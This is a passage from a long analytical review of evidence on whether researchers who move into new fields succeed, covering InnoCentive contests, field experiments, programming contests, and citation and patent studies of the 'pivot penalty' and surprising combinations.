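In Jones and Weinberg's data, laureates who finished their doctorates one year later did their prize-winning work only 0.3 years later on average. The delay would have been a full year if the timing depended only on years since training, and zero if it depended only on biological age. Laureates who qualified late therefore did their prize-winning work after fewer years of research, which suggests that some of the pattern in laureates' ages comes from age itself, or from what people learn before they qualify.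 This evidence is indirect, because many things can delay a doctorate, and the date of a chemistry doctorate doesn't show when a chemist took up biology.

The works scientists cite also get older, by about one month for every year of a career, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*.

The Nobel dataset includes the publication histories of 545 laureates, so a researcher could use it to measure time in the field by counting the years from each laureate's first paper on the subject of the prize to the prizewinning work. This would understate the experience of switchers, who often read and talk about a new subject for years before they publish on it. The researcher would also need the same figure for everyone else in the field, as a base rate.

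## Open contests for unsolved research problems

Organizers of open contests can list everyone who tried, including those who failed, whereas data on Nobel laureates leave out the failures. The best-known example is InnoCentive, which used broadcast search, a method in which a firm published a problem to a large crowd and paid only for a solution that worked.

### How InnoCentive's contests worked

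Between June 2001 and January 2005, 26 firms in ten countries used InnoCentive, a spin-off from the drug company Eli Lilly, to post the 166 problems that Jeppesen and Lakhani studied. InnoCentive's staff helped the firms write two or three pages on each problem, explaining what a solution had to do and stating the deadline and the prize. Prizes averaged about $30,000. Anyone with internet access could register, and about 80,000 people did. For 58% of the problems, entrants had to supply physical or experimental proof, such as a sample of a chemical. The others required only a written proposal.

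In all, 14,659 people opened at least one full problem statement, 993 submitted a solution and 59 won. Most worked alone, and none could see who else was competing. Firms accepted solutions to 49 of the problems. They awarded 75 prizes, because some problems had several winners and a few people won more than once.

Success varied widely by subject. *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving* (Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues, 2007), an earlier analysis of the same contests, reports that solvers succeeded on five of the seven biology problems and 22 of the 71 in chemical synthesis, but on only one of 16 in analytical chemistry and none of 11 in biochemistry. Some of these groups are too small to show which subjects suit contests, but the crowd of 80,000 failed to solve most of the problems it received.

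### Distance from the problem

Jeppesen and Lakhani asked everyone who had submitted a solution to rate where one problem lay relative to their field of expertise, from 1 (inside) through 4 (at the boundary) to 7 (outside). They received 320 complete answers, 39 of them from winners.

Jeppesen and Lakhani's model, which allows for people's own choice of whether to submit, has two stages. In simplified form, a person who opens a problem submits a solution if

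*a* + *u* > 0,

and a person who submits wins if

*b* + *v* > 0.

*a* combines the recorded facts that affect whether a person submits, such as the size of the prize, the proof required and the number of problems the person had opened before. Similarly, *b* combines the recorded facts that affect winning, including distance from the problem, sex, hours of work and familiarity with similar problems. Unrecorded factors, such as talent or confidence, go into *u* and *v*. If *u* and *v* are correlated, people who submit differ from people who don't in unrecorded ways that also affect their chances of winning, and the model adjusts for this.

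Jeppesen and Lakhani write that, in their full model, each additional step of distance on the seven-point scale raised the odds of winning by 3.3%, with a standard error of 0.017. The estimate is significant at the 10% level but narrowly misses the usual 5%. When they removed the 36 team entries, the estimate hardly changed but its *p*-value rose to 0.11, which they attributed to the smaller sample.

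The 3.3% appears to be a gain in percentage points of probability, which is a larger effect than 3.3% better odds, so the word "odds" is probably a slip. In a probit model like this one, the chance of winning is Φ(*b*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a respondent with average characteristics, the published coefficients give *b* ≈ 0.21. The slope of Φ there is about 0.39 and the coefficient on distance is 0.087, so one step in distance adds 0.39 × 0.087, or 3.4 percentage points, to the probability of winning. The same method gives women an advantage of 23.6 points, close to the 23.4 that Jeppesen and Lakhani report.

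But Φ(0.21) is 58%, and only 12% of the respondents won. The 58% is the model's estimate of an average person's chance of winning, before adjusting for who chose to submit. That would mean people who opened a problem and gave up would often have won if they had entered, which is hard to believe because firms had already failed to solve most of these problems. The first stage also counts only 320 people as having submitted, although 993 did, so it mixes the decision to enter with the decision to answer the survey. Winners answered about twice as often as losers.

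In the uncorrected data, winners and other respondents differ modestly. The published correlation of 0.088 between distance and winning implies that winners rated their problems at about 3.3 on average and other respondents at about 2.8. A gap this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time if distance made no difference. Both averages are below 4, so the typical winner was working inside their own field, though nearer its edge than other respondents were. Lakhani and colleagues summarized the result more strongly, writing that successful solvers worked at the boundary of their fields or outside them.

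Also, it was only after the contest, when winners knew they had won, that people rated how far the problem was from their expertise. Winners might have remembered the problem as closer because they had solved it, or as further away because their success surprised them. The survey doesn't show which tendency was stronger.

Even if outsiders' advantage is real, it may not extend to people from more distant fields. Jeppesen and Lakhani suspected that success rises with distance up to a point and then falls, and that their data covered only the rise because people who felt very far from a problem never entered. They tested for this rise and fall among those who did enter and found no significant sign of it.

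### Specialists with solutions from elsewhere

The study's entrants were well qualified, which retellings often leave out. Of the respondents, 65% had doctorates and 19% had other advanced degrees. On average, they had finished their education 16 years earlier. Winners reported spending 112 hours on their solutions, while other entrants reported spending 33. Few of these people were amateurs, so the study offers little evidence about amateurs' chances.

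Most winners (72.5%) also said that their solution built wholly or partly on earlier ones, although unsuccessful entrants gave similar answers. Lakhani and colleagues report that 55% of winners used their own earlier work and 60% used other people's, with some using both, and that more than half made major changes to what they had borrowed.

One firm's toxicologists and the outside experts they consulted could not explain a pathology that had appeared in a drug study. A protein crystallographer solved the problem within weeks using methods common in her field. Another problem called for a food-grade polymer delivery system, and firms paid four winners: an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agricultural business, an industrial scientist and a specialist in delivering drugs through the skin. Each used an approach familiar from their background.

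These examples fit Ben-David's explanation better than Kuhn's. The crystallographer succeeded because she knew crystallography, and we have no reason to think her ignorance of toxicology helped. The statistical result also fits Ben-David's explanation better, because the model compares people at different distances from the problem who were equally familiar with similar problems.

Specialists also did slightly better than generalists. When people registered, they chose their scientific interests from a list of about 60, and those who chose fewer were more likely to win. But a problem was more likely to be solved when its entrants had a wider range of interests between them. Lakhani and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation in that range raised the probability of a solution by 39%. This evidence suggests that the ideal crowd contains many kinds of specialist, each of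 whom may know only one or two subjects well.

The evidence for diversity is weaker than the 39% suggests. Solved problems attracted 17 submissions on average, compared with seven for unsolved ones. Lakhani and colleagues found that the number of submissions made no difference once they controlled for the range of entrants' interests. But the number and the range tend to rise together, since each additional entrant may bring a new interest, and their sample of 132 problems is small for separating the benefit of variety from the benefit of having more people try.

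### The result for women

Jeppesen and Lakhani's other main result was that women, whom they treated as socially marginal in science, were much more likely than men to win. The estimate was significant at the 1% level but rests on only seven women who won and answered the survey. The difference was much smaller among everyone who submitted a solution, though there sex was inferred from names by software.

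| Group | Women who won | Men who won | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who submitted | 9 of 113 (8.0%) | 50 of 880 (5.7%) | 1.4 |
| People who completed the survey | 7 of 32 (21.9%) | 32 of 288 (11.1%) | 2.0 |

The gap is wider in the survey because seven of the nine winning women answered it, but only a quarter of the other women did. Jeppesen and Lakhani tested for this kind of bias and found no significant sign of it, but a test with so few winning women could easily miss it. Among everyone who submitted, women's success rate was 2.3 percentage points higher than men's, with a standard error of about 2.7, which is compatible with no difference.

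### Later contests on the same platform

The closest thing to a replication found no overall advantage for outsiders. Acar and van den Ende (2016), in *Knowledge Distance, Cognitive Search, and Creativity*, studied InnoCentive contests from December 2009 to May 2012 and used the same seven-point scale. They wrote to 3,005 people, received 646 usable replies, and analyzed the 230 respondents whose contests had a winner by the time of the survey.

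The odds ratio for distance was 0.99, where 1 means no association with winning. This weakens the case for a general benefit from distance, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.76 to 1.29, so outsiders could still have a modest advantage or a modest disadvantage. Only 12 respondents were female, too few to settle the question about women.

Acar and van den Ende had expected distance to help only people who searched for a solution in a particular way. They asked entrants how many hours they had worked and whether they had drawn on a single area of knowledge or a wide variety. The combination of distance, effort and variety was significantly related to winning (odds ratio 0.48, *p* = 0.008):

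- Among people who worked long hours and drew on few areas, outsiders did better than insiders.
- Among people who worked long hours and drew on many areas, insiders did better than outsiders.
- Among people who put in little time, distance hardly mattered.

The proposed explanation is that insiders need to look in other fields to escape their usual solutions, while outsiders already have an unusual starting point and need to concentrate on learning the problem. For example, a toxicologist might benefit from reading widely in other sciences, but a crystallographer working on a toxicology problem would do better to study toxicology.

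This is plausible, and it fits the crystallographer's success, but people may have searched the way they did because of how well they were doing. An outsider who sees early on that a method from her field will work has no reason to consult five other fields and good reason to spend many hours on the details, while one with no promising idea may keep looking in new places. This would produce the same pattern even if telling outsiders to narrow their search didn't help them. Acar and van den Ende acknowledge that their data are correlational and recommend experiments. An interaction between three variables in a sample of this size also needs replication before anyone uses it to train researchers.

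### Roofers, carpenters and skaters

An experiment can avoid much of this difficulty by giving the same people problems from inside and outside their field. *Integrating Problem Solvers from Analogous Markets in New Product Ideation* (Franke, Poetz and Schreier, 2014) reports such an experiment with 71 roofers, 71 carpenters and 71 inline skaters. All three groups have safety equipment that is uncomfortable enough for people to leave it off. Roofers' belts dig into the skin, carpenters' masks make them sweat, and skaters' kneepads restrict movement.

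In telephone interviews, every participant suggested improvements to all three kinds of equipment, in random order and with up to five minutes for each. The interviews produced 639 ideas, a third of them for equipment that the participant used. Eight experts then rated the ideas for novelty and usefulness without knowing who had suggested them.

Outsiders' ideas were more novel but less immediately useful. Asking outsiders increased novelty almost two-thirds as much as asking lead users, people who have needs before most of the market does and who often improve products themselves. The gain was larger when the fields were further apart, as with skaters and roofers, and especially strong among the most novel ideas.

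The design rules out several explanations that are hard to exclude at InnoCentive. Each person was an insider for one problem and an outsider for two, so outsiders could not have done better just because they were smarter. Participants did not choose their problems, and Franke and colleagues counted bad ideas as well as good ones.

But the researchers had chosen fields that shared a problem, so the experiment provides little evidence about outsiders picked at random. The participants were users of safety equipment who needed no research training, and nobody built or tested their suggestions. Part of the novelty rating measured how much an idea differed from products already on sale in that market. A roofer could therefore score well by describing something ordinary from roofing that skaters had never seen. That would benefit skaters, but the ratings do not distinguish it from more creative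 thinking.

The lower usefulness scores matter for research problems. A firm looking for a new product can collect many odd ideas and develop the best one later. InnoCentive's entrants had to meet a firm's requirements to be paid, so a fresh idea earned them nothing until they made it work. This may be one reason a clear advantage in novelty did not clearly improve the odds of winning.

### Programmers working on biology

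The largest improvements came from contests in which programmers worked on biology problems. In one, Karim Lakhani and colleagues asked for software to label how gene segments had recombined in human immune cells. *Changing the rules of the game* describes how they launched the contest on TopCoder, an online community for programming contests, and invited algorithm specialists from outside biomedicine. Some entries ran more than 1,000 times faster than existing techniques, and some came close to the highest accuracy possible on the test data.

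The team's own report, *Prize-based contests can provide solutions to computational biology problems* (2013), describes more than 600 submissions in two weeks. Thirty of them beat MegaBLAST, a standard program from the US National Institutes of Health. That was about 5% of the submissions, but the organizers needed only the best one.

Programmers in the contest greatly improved software that immunologists used. It's unclear whether computational biologists would have done as well, because no group of them competed for the same prize under the same conditions. The improvement may have come from the number of attempts, or from skilled programmers spending time on code that nobody had tried hard to make fast. The entrants were also outsiders only to immunology, since they were experts in designing algorithms, which was the skill the task required.

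In a later contest, insiders did even more to prepare the problem. *Stepwise Distributed Open Innovation Contests for Software Development* describes an attempt to speed up PLINK, a program that geneticists use to find associations between genetic variants and traits such as diseases. The organizers took one statistical function out of about 98,000 lines of code, stated the task in general mathematical terms, and supplied the data as plain numbers with the references to genetics removed. Contestants had to make the function faster while keeping its results within 0.1% of PLINK's. This required almost no knowledge of genetics, so it hardly mattered that the programmers were outsiders to the field.

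*Advancing computational biology and bioinformatics research through open innovation competitions* describes three more contests, on grouping antibodies, filling in missing gene-expression data and searching a database of how cells respond to drugs. Each produced software that outperformed established methods. These are selected examples of successful contests, so they don't show how often such contests fail.

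### Why contests suit outsiders

In the InnoCentive and programming contests, insiders had already found and described the problem, and they could say what would count as a solution and test for it. An outsider who enters such a contest can skip much of what a field's researchers have to learn, including which questions are worth asking. The burden of knowledge is therefore much lighter than for someone who joins the field.

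The organizers paid only for success, so they could afford a very low success rate. If each submission has an independent probability *p* of meeting the requirements, the chance that at least one of *n* submissions does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

InnoCentive's problems attracted about ten submissions each, and roughly 4.6% of submissions won a prize. If submissions succeeded independently, these figures would give each problem a 37% chance of being solved. The actual rate was 30%, partly because the winning submissions were concentrated on certain problems. A firm could therefore get useful results even though more than nine in ten submissions failed.

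Paying only for the best entries also favours people whose work varies widely in quality. Suppose insiders' solutions have an average quality of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while outsiders' solutions average −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5. If a solution needs a quality of 0 to be acceptable, 50% of insiders and 37% of outsiders will succeed. If it needs a quality of 3, 0.13% of insiders and 0.98% of outsiders will succeed, so an outsider is about seven times as likely to succeed despite doing worse on average. An employer pays for every attempt, so it has more reason to care about the average.

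Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest that outsiders' approaches vary more than insiders'. The experiment with roofers, carpenters and skaters gives this some support, since outsiders' advantage in novelty was greatest among the most novel ideas. There is no such evidence for solutions that have to work, because the InnoCentive data record which submissions won but not how close the others came.

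## Publication and patent records of researchers who change fields

Contests show how outsiders do on problems that someone else has defined. Researchers who change fields usually have to find their own problem and persuade new colleagues that the answer matters. Publication databases record millions of such moves and how often other researchers cited the results. On average, the further researchers move, the fewer citations the resulting paper gets. But one large study appears to find the opposite, and the usual way of reconciling the two results doesn't work.

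### Measuring how far a researcher has moved

Hill and colleagues, who published their study in *Nature* in 2025, used the journals a paper cites as a guide to the knowledge it draws on. They counted how often each journal appeared in the references of an author's new paper, and did the same for the author's papers from the previous three years. If **a** is the list of counts for the earlier papers and **b** is the list for the new one, then

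pivot size = 1 − (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|).

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists. It is 1 when they contain the same journals in the same proportions and 0 when they have no journal in common.

Suppose a physicist's recent papers cite one physics journal 8 times and another 6 times, and her new paper cites the first journal 3 times and a biology journal 4 times. Written as vectors, these counts are (8, 6, 0) and (3, 0, 4). Multiplying the matching entries and adding them gives 24, and the vectors have lengths 10 and 5, so the similarity is 24/50 = 0.48. Her pivot size is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. If the new paper had cited only the biology journal, her pivot size would have been 1.

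Three researchers who wrote about COVID-19 in 2020 illustrate the range of pivot scores. One, who had mostly modelled crime, scored 0.95 for a paper on forecasting the epidemic. Another scored 0.51 for moving from HIV and influenza vaccines to a coronavirus vaccine. The third had already studied a related coronavirus in camels and scored 0.18.

The formula does not account for how similar two journals are. By this measure, a researcher who switches from citing one immunology journal to another moves as far as one who leaves immunology for geology. Hill and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with 154 broad fields instead of about 40,000 journals. Only 5% of papers then had pivots above 0.5, but papers with larger pivots still did worse.

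A database can also show a false large pivot if it merges two people who share a name. To check for this, the team compared the database records of ten researchers with pivots above 0.95 with their CVs and online profiles. All ten had written the papers in question.

### The pivot penalty

Hill and colleagues' main analysis covers 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were hits (the top 5% of their field and year), compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. They call this decline the pivot penalty. Average citations also fell, from about 30% above the norm for the field and year for the smallest pivots to about 55% below it for the largest.

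The relationship was negative in 93.5% of the 153 fields with enough papers to test. The ten exceptions together contained 0.18% of the papers. The three largest exceptions were branches of computing, where the measure works less well. Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, and the database treats each year's proceedings as a new journal, so people who keep citing the same conference can appear to have moved. The larger branches of computing showed the usual penalty.

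Some of the gap arises because researchers who make large moves differ from those who don't, so Hill and colleagues also compared papers by the same person. In a sample from 2005 to 2010, the estimated difference in hit rate between a pivot of 0 and a pivot of 1 was 7.5 percentage points across all authors, but 4.1 points within each author's own work. Differences between researchers therefore accounted for nearly half of the raw gap. Lasting differences in ability cannot explain the rest, though a person might still give less time to a side project than to their main work.

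Large pivots did relatively worse as the standard for success rose. They should have done relatively better if outsiders' work varies more, which is the argument that applied to contests. That argument is better than saying that newcomers do well on average, a claim very few people who cite Kuhn make. Among the 0.1% most cited papers, large pivots were 73% rarer than among papers in general. At that rate, a group that wrote a tenth of all papers would have written 2.7% of the most cited ones. Small pivots were about three times as common as large ones in the top tenth of papers, and up to seven times as common at higher thresholds.

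The penalty also grew over the five decades, becoming steeper in 88% of fields. The burden-of-knowledge argument predicts this growth. Benjamin Jones, who proposed that argument, co-wrote the study. But other changes over the same period, such as growing competition for space in leading journals, could also have made moving harder.

These figures exclude unpublished papers. Hill and colleagues examined 1.07 million preprints (drafts posted online) from 2015 to 2018. Nearly all of those with the smallest pivots were published within five years, but only two-thirds of those with the largest pivots were. Hill and colleagues conclude in their supplement that counting unpublished work would lower the hit rate for the largest pivots by about two-thirds. This seems to be a mistake, because if two-thirds of these papers are published and 2.2% of the published ones are hits, the overall rate is about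 1.5%, which is one-third lower.

Researchers can pivot without changing fields, by citing new journals while staying in their subject. When researchers first published in a new broad field, as when a chemist publishes in biology, their average pivot size rose from about 0.5 to about 0.7. Hill and colleagues estimate that an increase of this size lowers the chance of a hit by about 2 percentage points, or 40% of the average. They based this estimate on the general relationship between pivots and hits, so it does not show how often papers by people who had changed fields were hits.

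### When events push people to move

Researchers may change direction because their current work is going badly. A fairer test of the effect of moving uses an outside event that makes some researchers move regardless of how their work is going. Hill and colleagues used retractions, in which a journal withdraws a paper because its results are unreliable.

They identified 18,505 researchers who had cited one of these papers at least twice before its retraction but had not written it. They compared them with researchers who had similar publication records and had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the first group's average pivot size rose by 0.037 relative to the comparison group, and their hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points. Among the larger group of 164,988 who had cited a retracted paper at least once, pivot size rose by 0.025 and the hit rate fell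 by 0.4 points. It makes sense that researchers who had relied more on a retracted paper moved further.

If the retraction reduced hits only by making people move, we can estimate the effect of moving by dividing the drop in hit rate by the increase in pivot size. The published estimate for the 18,505 is that going from a pivot of 0 to a pivot of 1 lowers the hit rate by 19 points, more than four times the 4.1 points found by comparing each author's own papers. Forced moves may well turn out worse than chosen ones. But a retraction can also do damage by wasting a project or making colleagues wary of the whole topic, and this method would wrongly attribute that damage to the move.

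A smaller test in psychology suggests that such damage matters. In 2015 a large project failed to reproduce 64 of 100 psychology results. Hill and colleagues followed 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited the papers that failed. Their average pivot size rose by only 0.014, yet their hit rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. The same division would imply that a full pivot lowers the chance of a hit by 112 percentage points, which is impossible. The estimate is very imprecise, so the true figure could be much smaller, but failed replications probably harm researchers even if they do not pivot.

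The retraction study is therefore good evidence that researchers do worse after losing the basis of their work, but weaker evidence about how much of the decline comes from moving to another subject. Researchers driven out of a subject also differ from Ben-David's role hybrids, who moved because they had a method that another field could use.

COVID-19 drew researchers to a new subject rather than driving them from an old one. Hill and colleagues collected about 95,500 papers on the disease from 2020. Because the papers were too recent to judge by citations, the team rated each one by its journal, using the share of the journal's earlier papers that became hits. Researchers who had moved further from their previous work to study the disease generally published in lower-rated journals, whether or not they had a grant for the COVID-19 research.

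However, the pattern was less consistent for COVID-19 research. Large pivots did worse in 59.5% of the fields with enough COVID-19 papers to test, compared with 89.5% for other work that year. Some of these fields had only a few dozen papers on the disease, so chance may explain much of the difference. Nobody had yet spent years studying this virus, which may also have mattered.

### Unusual combinations in conventional papers

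Brian Uzzi and colleagues produced the best-known evidence that unusual ideas pay off, in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013). They examined every pair of journals in the references of 17.9 million papers and compared how often each pair occurred with how often it would occur by chance. The score for a pair was

*z* = (observed − expected) / standard deviation.

A low score means an unusual pair. A paper counted as novel if the tenth percentile of its scores was below zero, meaning that at least some of its pairs were rarer than chance would produce. It counted as conventional if its median score was in the top half of all papers. Papers that were both novel and conventional did best, with about 9% reaching the top 5% by citations. Papers with only one of the two qualities did little better than average.

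Hill and colleagues found that papers from large pivots tended to contain the novel pairs, so researchers who moved were trying something new to science and not just new to themselves. But their papers had less of the conventional grounding. This suggests that the pivot penalty arises because people who move bring new connections but don't know the field's standard literature well enough to build on it.

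The data give little support to the idea that researchers who change fields have fewer hits because they lack grounding in the new field's literature. When Hill and colleagues compared papers from 2010 with almost the same conventionality score, the hit rate still differed by about 10 points between a pivot of 0 and a pivot of 1. But the score only measures how usual a paper's pairs of cited journals are, so a lack of grounding may still matter in ways it misses. For example, someone new to biology can copy a standard reference list without knowing which of the experiments in it are reliable.

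Uzzi and colleagues' result also concerns papers rather than people. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* distinguishes how narrowly a researcher specializes from how many disciplines a single paper draws on. Two specialists can write a paper that combines their subjects in an unusual way without either of them changing fields. Unusual combinations can therefore be beneficial even if individuals who change direction face a penalty.

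### Surprising papers and distant audiences

*Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023) reports the apparent exception to the pivot penalty. It is the published version of the study, described earlier, that separated career, team and expedition novelty. To measure how surprising a paper is, Shi and Evans needed a model of what scientists would expect.

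Their model treats each paper as a combination of topics, taken from its keywords, and separately as a combination of the journals it cites. It places every topic or journal *i* in a space of hidden dimensions, which roughly correspond to scientific fields. The number *θ*ᵢ𝑑 is the probability that *i* belongs to dimension *d*. Another number, *r*ᵢ, represents how prominent *i* is. The expected number of papers containing a combination *h* is

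*λ*ₕ = (Σ𝑑 Πᵢ *θ*ᵢ𝑑) × Πᵢ *r*ᵢ,

where the products run over everything in *h*. Scientists, on this model, mostly combine things that are close together and well known. The surprise score keeps only the part about closeness:

surprise = −log(Σ𝑑 Πᵢ *θ*ᵢ𝑑).

For example, suppose there are two dimensions, and two physics journals each belong to the first with probability 0.9 and to the second with probability 0.1. Together they score −log(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.20. Replacing one with a biology journal whose probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9 raises the score to −log(0.09 + 0.09), or about 1.71.

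Shi and Evans fitted the model to the literature up to each year and used it to predict the next year's combinations. In biomedicine, it ranked a real combination of topics above a random one 98% of the time. Biomedical papers with the most surprising mix of journals were about four times as likely as an average paper to be among the 10% most cited of their year. Papers with the most surprising mix of topics were twice as likely, and papers that were most surprising in both respects were about five times as likely.

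The strongest of Shi and Evans's three predictors of hit papers was expedition novelty, the distance between the journals where a paper's authors have published and the journal where the paper appears. Papers with the greatest distance were 3.5 times as likely as average to be hits. Shi and Evans concluded that surprising advances most commonly occur when scientists from one field publish solutions for an audience in a distant field.

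The accuracy figure sounds more impressive than it is, because most random combinations of medical topics make no sense. In the journal's peer review file, a reviewer of *Science and Technology Advance through Surprises Produced by Expeditions of Outsiders* asked how well one could do by predicting that old combinations would recur. Shi and Evans replied that fewer than 15% of each year's combinations were repeats, and that this method would score about 0.15 on their scale. That score is wrong, because random guessing scores 0.5. With ties counted as half, as is standard, the simple method scores at most about 0.58. Their model still scores far higher, so the mistake doesn't affect their conclusion.

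The supplement, which has the same title, reports a more troubling result. Shi and Evans built a second version of the model using a transformer, a type of neural network. It predicted new combinations with about 99% accuracy, but its surprise scores did not predict hits. If papers succeed because they violate scientists' expectations, a model that captures those expectations at least as well as the first should also identify the hits. Shi and Evans think the second model's scores no longer measure surprise properly. They may be right, but then the link with citations depends on how their first model defines distance and not just on how hard a paper was to predict.

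The surprise score may also partly measure the length of a reference list, which the formula doesn't adjust for. Adding a journal multiplies every term in the sum by a number no greater than 1, so the score can rise but never fall. Papers with many references also tend to be hits more often. In Hill and colleagues' data, the estimated hit rate at a pivot of 0 was 9% for papers with at least five references and 15% for those with at least 50.

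Expedition novelty avoids that problem because it is an average, but it may make a paper in a general journal such as *Nature* look like a long expedition even if its authors haven't changed subject. For each journal *i* in which the authors have published, the distance to the new paper's journal *v* is 1 − Σ𝑑 *θ*ᵢ𝑑*θ*ᵥ𝑑. A physicist who returns to the same specialized journal in the example above has a distance of 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. A general journal that covers both fields equally, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, is at a distance of 0.5 from every journal, including itself. With ten fields, the distance would be 0.9.

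Leading general journals also publish many highly cited papers, so this could produce much of the association with hits. This is a particular concern in physics, where the association was strongest. All the physics papers came from 12 journals, including *Physical Review Letters*, which is among the broadest and most prestigious of them. Comparing papers within the same journal would show how much of the association remains.

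### Can both results be right?

One possible reading is that Hill and colleagues asked how an average move turns out, while Shi and Evans asked where surprising successes come from. Both answers could then be correct, because a group with a low success rate can still produce many of the successes if it is large enough.

Shi and Evans, however, sorted published papers by distance into 30 groups of equal size and calculated the fraction of hits in each. Their result is therefore also about how the average paper fares, and the fraction of hits rises with distance. This doesn't show that distant expeditions produce most of the hits. If the figure of 3.5 refers to the top group, that group produced about 12% of them.

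Rejection by journals doesn't explain the disagreement either. One reviewer suggested that unusual papers look successful because only the best of them survive peer review. Suppose that 35% of the most distant expeditions are hits once published, compared with 10% of ordinary papers, and that nearly all ordinary papers reach print. Journals would have to permanently reject more than 70% of the expeditions to erase the advantage. Judging by the preprint data, about a third of the largest pivots go unpublished. Besides, Hill and colleagues also studied published papers and found a penalty.

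The studies define success differently. Hill and colleagues compared each paper with others in its field and year, while Shi and Evans compared it with all biomedical papers from that year. Suppose 4% of papers in one field and 16% in another rank in the top tenth of all biomedical papers. If researchers who move from the first field to the second get 10% of their papers into that top tenth, they do worse than the specialists they join but two and a half times as well as those they left. Shi and Evans would record a gain, and Hill and colleagues would record a penalty. Moves in the other direction would cancel this out unless more researchers moved toward highly cited fields than away from them. That seems plausible, but neither study reports it.

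They also measure distance differently, so a physicist's paper for biologists can count as a long expedition but a small pivot. Perhaps researchers do well when they take what they know to a new audience and badly when they rely on knowledge they have only just learned. This would fit the history of radio astronomy and the case of the crystallographer who solved a toxicology problem.

Papers that are written for a new audience but cite familiar work may be too rare to explain much of the difference. Shi and Evans found that scientists cite journals similar to the one they are publishing in about five times as intensively as distant ones. Most people who write for a new audience therefore cite that audience's literature, which makes their pivot large. Hill and colleagues likewise found that pivots are larger when people publish in a new field.

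Settling this would require calculating both distances for the same papers, judging success within each field, and separating general journals from specialized ones. Until then, the pivot penalty is the better guide to what happens when a typical researcher changes fields, because it still appears in comparisons within fields and within individual careers. The idea that outsiders succeed by bringing familiar methods to a new audience is still a good hypothesis, but Shi and Evans' data don't yet establish it.

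### Inventors who enter new fields

Patent records show a similar pattern and provide more evidence on what might reduce the penalty. In *Paradise of Novelty—Or Loss of Human Capital?*, Sam Arts and Lee Fleming (2018) found that when inventors began patenting in fields that were new to them, their inventions became more novel but less valuable. In the experiment with roofers, carpenters and skaters, outsiders' suggestions were also more novel and less useful.

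Arts and Fleming attribute both changes to the knowledge that inventors leave behind. Someone who enters a new field is less tied to its usual solutions, but can no longer rely on years of experience to tell which ideas will work. If this explanation is right, access to other people's expertise should help, and the loss of value was smaller for inventors who worked with experts in the new field or used scientific literature. But an inventor may be more likely to find an expert partner when the idea is already promising, so part of this benefit could come from better projects.

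Hill and colleagues also found a pivot penalty among 1.72 million American patents. Large pivots did worse under all five classification systems they used, which ranged from 9 broad sections to more than 200,000 narrow subgroups, though the gap was smallest with the broadest sections. Among 802,000 patents owned by publicly traded companies, larger pivots were worth less, as estimated from how the share price moved when the patent was issued. Investors have no reason to care whether other inventors accept a newcomer, so this result makes it less likely that the penalty is only a matter of reputation.

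Shi and Evans found no significant association between inventors' backgrounds and hit patents. They suggest that inventors cross boundaries so often that doing so no longer distinguishes unusual patents. Companies also often choose what their inventors work on. An inventor assigned to a new product is more like the researchers displaced by retractions than like someone who has seen a use for a method in another field.

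### Citations, reputation and later work

None of these studies directly measures the kind of breakthrough Kuhn described. The top 0.1% of 25.8 million papers is still about 26,000 papers, and most of those are useful methods, reviews or important results within an existing paradigm. Hill and colleagues also found that later patents were less likely to cite papers with large pivots. This makes it harder to dismiss the penalty as a quirk of academic citation, but a patent citation is no better a sign of a new paradigm than an academic one.

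Important work by outsiders might also take longer to gain recognition. The penalty was similar whether Hill and colleagues counted citations over two, five or ten years, so ordinary delays don't explain it. But even a ten-year count would have been too short for Grassmann's algebra, which went almost unread for decades.

Shi and Evans found a different pattern among Nobel laureates, taking each laureate's most cited paper as the prizewinning work. These papers combined unusual topics but cited a less surprising mix of journals than average. Shi and Evans interpret this as bias, with disciplines awarding prizes to work they recognize as their own. It is equally possible that many of the greatest discoveries come from people who know one discipline's literature very well and see something new in it. The prize data cannot distinguish these explanations, because a discipline would produce the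 same list of winners whether it undervalued outsiders or had few good ones.

Reputation could produce a pivot penalty even if moving had no effect on the quality of people's work. Researchers know the established names in their field and may overlook an equally good paper by a stranger. Hill and colleagues tested this by comparing papers by the same author in the same journal, which should reach similar readers. The penalty was 26% smaller than in the ordinary comparison of each author's own papers, so differences in audience seem to explain some of the penalty but not most of it. The test is imperfect because a broad journal has many groups of readers, and an author may be well known to only one of them.

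The penalty for changing subject was no smaller for beginners, who have less reputation to lose, than for established researchers. In comparisons of each author's own papers, going from a pivot of 0 to a pivot of 1 lowered the hit rate by 5.0 points in the first three years of a career, 3.7 points in years four to nine, and 3.1 points after that. The differences between these figures are within the margin of error, but there is no sign that people who are both early in their careers and new to a subject escape the penalty.

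A more serious limitation is that pivot size describes a single paper, while a change of field can last for the rest of a career. Suppose a researcher would write ten more papers in her old field, each with a 5% chance of being a hit. If she moves, her first three papers have a 3% chance each, but the next seven have a 7% chance each because her old training gives her an advantage once she has learned the new subject. She can expect 0.5 hits if she stays and 0.58 if she moves. A study of pivots would count her poor start as a penalty but, because it looks back only three years, would not attribute her later hits to the move.

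Hill and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing papers with all of an author's earlier work instead of only the last three years of it, and the penalty remained. But this comparison doesn't show how the researcher would have done over the same period if she had never changed fields.

Following researchers for longer gives mixed results. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2019) found that the most productive tenth of scientists switched topics less than others in roughly the first 12 years of their careers, but more than others after that. Perhaps people benefit from mastering one subject before taking up another. Productive scientists may also attract the students and collaborators who make switching easy. The study measured productivity by the number of papers, not their importance.

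*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) examined people who changed discipline when they applied for a doctorate, before they had a research reputation to lose. Universities were less likely to admit them than other applicants. This disadvantage was about three-quarters smaller when they had a recommendation letter from someone who published in the new discipline, although the study describes this evidence as only suggestive. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate than other students and no more likely to have exceptional publication or citation records.

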